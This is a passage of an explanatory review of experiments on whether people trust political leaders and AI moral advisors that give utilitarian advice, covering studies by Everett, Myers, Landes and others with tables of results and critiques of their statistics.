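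Participants read a leader's position and rated how trustworthy the leader was and how likely they were to trust the leader's advice on other issues. In a separate task, they voted for one of two leaders to manage $87.89 that other people had donated to the children's charity UNICEF. The winner could keep some of the money, so the vote was partly a judgment about honesty.

| | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
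|---|---|---|
| Trust in the utilitarian leader (1–7) | 3.35 | 4.51 |
| Trust in the non-utilitarian leader (1–7) | 4.95 | 3.98 |
| Votes for the utilitarian leader | 28% | 60% |
| Votes for the utilitarian leader, adjusted for participants' policy preferences and demographics | 21% | 50% |

Utilitarian leaders lost 1.60 points of trust when they accepted harm and gained 0.53 points when they favored impartial help. This contrast was in the same direction in all 22 countries, though it was weakest in Israel, South Korea and China. So people did not want leaders to put their own country first, at least with medicine or protective equipment.

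The voting results are less clear. They suggest that, once the analysis adjusted for people's own policy preferences, people did not prefer an impartial leader but still strongly avoided one who accepted harm. Agreement with the leader's policy may therefore explain much of the impartial leader's advantage in the vote. The choice of charity may also have helped, because UNICEF works across the world and a leader who cares about foreigners is an obvious person to manage its money. A second planned analysis, using a different statistical model, did not reach statistical significance, although all the follow-up models gave results in the same direction. Nearly half the participants failed a comprehension check for the voting task, but including them gave similar results.

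The ventilator dilemma is also a problem for the idea that people object to using someone as a means. An older patient who is refused a ventilator dies because there are too few machines, and the death does not help save anyone. In that respect the case resembles the switch case, where participants did not trust utilitarians less. Yet utilitarian leaders won only 15% to 40% of the votes in the three harm dilemmas. People may object to treating patients unequally, or they may hold leaders to a stricter standard than bystanders at a railway track.

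In *Vaccine Nationalism Counterintuitively Erodes Public Trust in Leaders*, Colombatto, Everett and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at sharing across borders. They ran seven experiments with 4,215 people, including nationally representative samples from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, which all had large vaccine surpluses. Participants trusted leaders who would share vaccines with other countries more than leaders who would stockpile them. The preference held for other diseases and appeared in both ratings and behavior. Even the more nationalistic participants shared it, which makes it harder to explain only by agreement with the leaders' policies, though a nationalist can still think that a surplus should go abroad.

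Civil servants predicted the opposite, that the public would trust leaders more if they kept vaccines at home. A group of non-experts also failed to predict the result. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that policymakers may overestimate how self-interested other people are.

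## Do people distrust AI systems that give utilitarian moral advice?

People trust AI systems less than human experts as moral advisors, and in some dilemmas they trust either kind of advisor less for giving utilitarian advice. But Everett's experiments do not show that utilitarian advice reduces trust in an AI more than it reduces trust in a human. Newer studies with real language models suggest that people often follow an AI's moral advice even when they rate the AI as less trustworthy than a person.

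### Two predictions

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system meant to help people make ethical decisions. Its supporters hope it will be available at any hour, predict consequences better than people can, and have no personal ties to bias it. But its developers would have to decide what it should recommend when ethical theories disagree, such as on whether to kill one person to save several.

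Everett's work on humans gave him reason to expect that people would trust an AI less if it gave utilitarian advice. If people take a refusal to sacrifice someone as a sign of commitment to others, they may look for the same sign in a machine. People also tend to trust algorithms less than humans even when the algorithms perform as well or better, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. They lose confidence in a statistical model faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. In moral decisions, the aversion seems to come from a belief that machines have no inner experience.

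But people might also forgive an AI for being utilitarian because they expect it to be. In 2015, Malle and colleagues found that people blamed an AI less than a human for making the utilitarian choice in a sacrificial dilemma. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, cite this result as a reason people might tolerate utilitarian advice from an AI. They also suggest that people might not tolerate it, because an AI that recommends killing someone may shield the humans behind it from responsibility.

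Everett treated the question as open. When an interviewer for the University of Kent's *Moral Minds* asked whether his findings about political leaders also apply to AI, he replied that this was "exactly what I'm seeking to find out". His current project runs from 2024 to 2029 and includes a system's moral framework among the possible causes of trust, according to the University of Kent's *Trust in Moral Machines*. For the first of their 2025 studies, he and Simon Myers, a behavioral scientist at Warwick Business School, predicted in advance only that people would trust human advisors more than AI ones, and planned to explore whether the kind of advice made a difference.

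### The same advice from a human and an AI

Myers and Everett ran four studies with a total of 2,604 people in the United Kingdom and registered their plans before collecting data. In Study 1 (1,008 people), half the participants read advice from human experts and the other half read the same advice from artificial moral advisors. Each participant saw two dilemmas, with a different advisor for each. One advisor endorsed the sacrifice for "the greater good", and the other rejected it because killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

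In one of the two dilemmas, the death was a means of saving the others. For example, people hiding in a cellar could smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers would not find them. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone on a damaged submarine could redirect oxygen from one unconscious person to a larger group.

Participants trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones, were less willing to trust them on other issues and would blame someone more for following their advice. This gap in trust was wider when the death was a side effect of saving others than when it was a means (*p* = .010). Utilitarian advice lowered trust only when the death was a means.

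Study 2 (1,030 people) compared the first kind of dilemma with dilemmas about impartial beneficence. One of the impartial beneficence dilemmas was a version of Janet's choice, from the 2018 research, between spending time with her lonely mother and rebuilding houses for strangers. Participants again trusted AI advisors less than human ones. They also trusted utilitarian advisors less in both kinds of dilemma, so favoring strangers did not make advisors more trusted, although it had done so for political leaders during the pandemic.

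| | Study 1: death as a means | Study 1: death as a side effect | Study 2: instrumental harm | Study 2: impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who favored the utilitarian option | 42% | 70% | 45% | 22% |
| Participants who favored the other option | 46% | 18% | 47% | 67% |
| Advisor with more trust | Non-utilitarian | Utilitarian | Non-utilitarian | Non-utilitarian |
| Advisor with more trust, controlling for agreement | Non-utilitarian | Non-utilitarian | Non-utilitarian | No reliable difference |

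The last row shows the difference in trust that remained after Myers and Everett accounted for people's tendency to trust advisors who agree with them. They scored each participant's agreement with the advice from −3 to 3. Someone who was certain that the baby should live, for instance, scored 3 with an advisor who rejected the killing and −3 with one who endorsed it. They then compared trust in the two kinds of advisor at the same level of agreement. Participants gave their own answers before they saw any advice, a safeguard that the hospital study by Bostyn and colleagues lacked.

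Whether participants agreed with the advice affected their trust much more than the type of advice did. Agreement explained the whole penalty for endorsing impartial beneficence, where two thirds of participants thought the person should help those close to them. A small penalty for the utilitarian advisor remained in the dilemmas about instrumental harm. Participants were almost evenly split on these dilemmas, so agreement could not have favored the non-utilitarian advisor by much, unlike in the footbridge case.

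The strength of the evidence for this small penalty is unclear. For impartial beneficence, the paper's table of controlled results reports a very large test statistic for the type of advice (*F* = 74.49) with *p* = .861, but no single test could produce both. The statistic may describe the difference before controlling for agreement. If so, the same may be true of the statistic for instrumental harm (*F* = 56.15), which would make the remaining penalty look more certain than it is.

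### Is there an extra penalty for a utilitarian AI?

People trust an adviser less if it is an AI and less if it endorses instrumental harm, so a utilitarian AI gets low trust ratings. This does not mean that people mind utilitarian advice more when it comes from an AI. Suppose participants rate their trust in a human who rejects the sacrifice at 5 out of 7, being an AI lowers the rating by 0.3 points, and endorsing the sacrifice lowers it by 0.4. If the two effects simply add up, a utilitarian AI gets 4.3. Only a rating below 4.3 would mean that there is an extra penalty for utilitarian advice from an AI.

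Myers and Everett found no such extra penalty for AI advisors. The effect of the advice on trust did not differ significantly between human and AI advisors in Study 1 (*p* = .059) or Study 2 (*p* = .129). When they controlled for agreement in Study 2, the penalty for endorsing instrumental harm was significantly larger for *humans* (*p* = .019). Judging by the paper's coefficients, it appears to have been about three times as large for humans as for AI advisors among participants who leaned neither way.

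A single result at *p* = .019 among several such tests is weak evidence that people are more lenient toward utilitarian machines than toward utilitarian humans. The estimates from the other controlled comparisons are in the same direction, but none is statistically significant. Together, these results make a large extra penalty for AI unlikely, although the studies could have missed a small one.

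The headline of Everett's University of Kent project page, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, adds "especially when it's utilitarian". This is accurate if it means people trust a utilitarian AI less than a non-utilitarian one, at least when the advice is to use someone's death as a means. But a reader could easily conclude that utilitarian advice widens the gap in trust between AI and humans, which the studies do not support. The university's news item, *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*, is clearer because it says utilitarian advice lowers trust in "human and AI alike".

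Participants' expectations may explain why utilitarian advice did not reduce trust in the AI more. In Study 2, they were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice and when a human gave utilitarian advice, and they trusted an advisor less when the advice surprised them. This fits the explanation that Malle and colleagues' result suggested. But participants still trusted the AI less than a human, even though they expected it to give utilitarian advice.

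### Advisors who never change their minds

People might distrust AI advisors because they expect them to be erratic. Studies 3a and 3b tested this by showing participants how several unlabeled advisors answered three versions of one dilemma. Participants rated the advisors' trustworthiness before learning that at least one was supposedly an AI, so the ratings are about moral advisors in general. Participants then guessed which advisors were human and which were AI.

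Study 3a (189 people) used the crying baby case. In one variant, the father would smother the baby with a pillow instead of his hand, which should make no moral difference. In another, the killing would save 100 people instead of five. One advisor always rejected the killing, a second accepted it only to save 100 people, and a third accepted it only with the pillow. Participants trusted the first advisor most and thought it the most likely to be human. Myers and Everett had predicted both results for the second advisor.

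This result had two possible explanations, because the only advisor who never wavered was also the only one who never endorsed the killing. Most participants also thought killing the baby was wrong even to save 100 people, so they may not have seen the second advisor's change of mind as reasonable.

Study 3b (377 people) therefore added an advisor who always endorsed the sacrifice, and used a dilemma that had divided people more evenly in a pilot study. In it, a man with a bomb tells an employee named James to kill a random colleague, or everyone else in the building will die. The irrelevant change replaced James with a woman named Julie, and the relevant one raised the number of people saved from five to about 1,000.

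Participants again most trusted the advisor who always refused, and least trusted the erratic advisor, who would let Julie kill but not James. The advisor who always endorsed the sacrifice came in between, even though participants agreed with that advisor least. Consistency therefore seems to increase trust somewhat, as the predictability account would suggest. But predictability doesn't explain why participants trusted the advisor who always refused more than the one who always endorsed the sacrifice, since both were equally predictable.

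Agreement does not explain the result either, because participants agreed about equally with the advisor who always refused to sacrifice someone and the one who would do so to save 1,000 people, yet trusted the first more. One interpretation, based on Hoffman and his colleagues' envelope game, is that participants trusted the second advisor less because that advisor's commitment not to kill depended on how many lives were at stake. Study 3b did not test this.

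When asked to pick the advisor most likely to be an AI, 48.5% of participants chose the one who always endorsed the sacrifice, about twice the 25% expected from random guessing among four advisors. In Study 3a, which had no such advisor, participants thought the erratic advisor was most likely to be an AI. Myers and Everett conclude that people may dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions because they expect machines to be consistently utilitarian, rather than because they expect mistakes. That is plausible, but their studies did not test whether people who expect more utilitarian advice from an AI also trust it less.

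### Winning trust and giving good advice

These results create a dilemma for developers, according to Myers and Everett. An artificial moral advisor should give good advice, and people must also trust it enough to use it. To increase trust, a developer might build one that never endorses a sacrifice and never changes its answer. Yet in some situations the best advice may be utilitarian, or may depend on details in ways that users find hard to predict. A system designed to win trust could therefore give worse advice and deserve that trust less. How often this would happen depends on which moral advice is best, which trust ratings don't measure.

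Telling users what they already believe would defeat the purpose of an advisor, and it might not gain their trust. In Studies 1 and 2, participants who agreed with a human advisor tended to expect to agree again on a different problem. Agreeing with an AI advisor raised this expectation less, as if participants suspected its good advice was due to luck.

Myers and Everett suggest that AI advisors could instead be useful for raising utilitarian options that a human would hesitate to mention for fear of looking callous. This makes sense only if people judge an AI less harshly than a human for raising them, and the main evidence for that in their studies is the single result at *p* = .019.

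People could also trust an AI too much because it seems intelligent. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ask whether people infer an AI's morality from its intelligence. Some philosophers think a more intelligent agent would be better at discovering moral truths and would be motivated to follow them. According to the orthogonality thesis, however, an agent can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. Today's more capable AI systems do tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who assumes that an intelligent system is also moral may therefore be right about today's systems only because of that training, and would be badly mistaken about an intelligent system that lacked it.

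### Do people follow advice from an AI?

All four of the 2025 studies used short written descriptions in one country, and none tested whether participants would use an artificial advisor. Myers and Everett deliberately avoided the look of a real chatbot. Participants tended to rate the AI advisors above the midpoint of the trust scale, so they generally trusted them, but less than they trusted humans. In their 2026 review of research on trust in AI, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trust from trusting behavior, and newer experiments suggest that the difference matters for moral advice.

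In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in the United Kingdom advice on everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. The language model GPT-4o wrote all the advice, which was either altruistic or selfish, but participants read that it came from either ChatGPT or a man with a doctorate in philosophy.

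Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy than ChatGPT when the advice was altruistic, and saw no difference when it was selfish. They thought the advice was equally good under either name. It also seemed to influence them equally. Whichever name was attached, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice. But the study was too small to show that the two names were equally persuasive. The estimated difference was about 2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way.

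In Study 2 (490 people), participants answered a dilemma, chatted with a language model called AdviceAI, and then answered again after reading its advice on the dilemma. The researchers had instructed the model to give some participants useless advice in the chat. It told one person with lazy teammates to try daily "interpretive dance sessions" and potted plants. Participants who received useless advice rated AdviceAI far lower than those who received good advice, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced both groups about equally. Answers moved by an average of 18.5 points out of 100, but that figure counts changes in either direction, so the advice may not have caused all of the movement.

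Study 3 compared advice with good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people consider each of an AI's answers separately and defer to those that seem good enough.

Other work also suggests that people think well of the advice itself. Landes and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, in which people rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. Terwiesch, Nave and Meincke of the Wharton School found that people had trouble telling AI and human ethical advice apart and trusted both, according to the research society ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026). These results are compatible with algorithm aversion if it is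 mainly a judgment about the advisor, as it was in the laptop study.

None of these results shows how people respond to utilitarian advice from a real language model. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued from either utilitarian or deontological principles. The two versions were about equally effective at moving people toward the principles they argued from, although we would expect the utilitarian version to be less persuasive if people resisted utilitarian machines. Two weeks later, people who had talked to the utilitarian version still gave more weight to outcomes than those who had talked to the deontological version (*d* = 0.73).

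Participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered particular conclusions without changing their general outlook. In a second experiment, however, Lyu and colleagues found that the conversations also affected how people judged social and political policies. The first experiment had no human persuader for comparison, and being persuaded by a chatbot is not the same as trusting it. Still, the results are evidence against a strong aversion to utilitarian AI.

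*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and Zhao with 447 people in China. Participants chatted with a scripted bot, which then either accepted or rejected harming one person to save more. They attributed slightly more moral emotion to the bot when it accepted the harm. Zhang suggested that they may have seen its answer as concern for saving as many lives as possible. In Everett's 2018 research, by contrast, people thought a human who approved of a sacrifice had much more strategic motives than one who rejected it. The two experiments differed in country, dilemmas and questions, so comparing them cannot show whether people interpret the same judgment more kindly when it comes from a machine.
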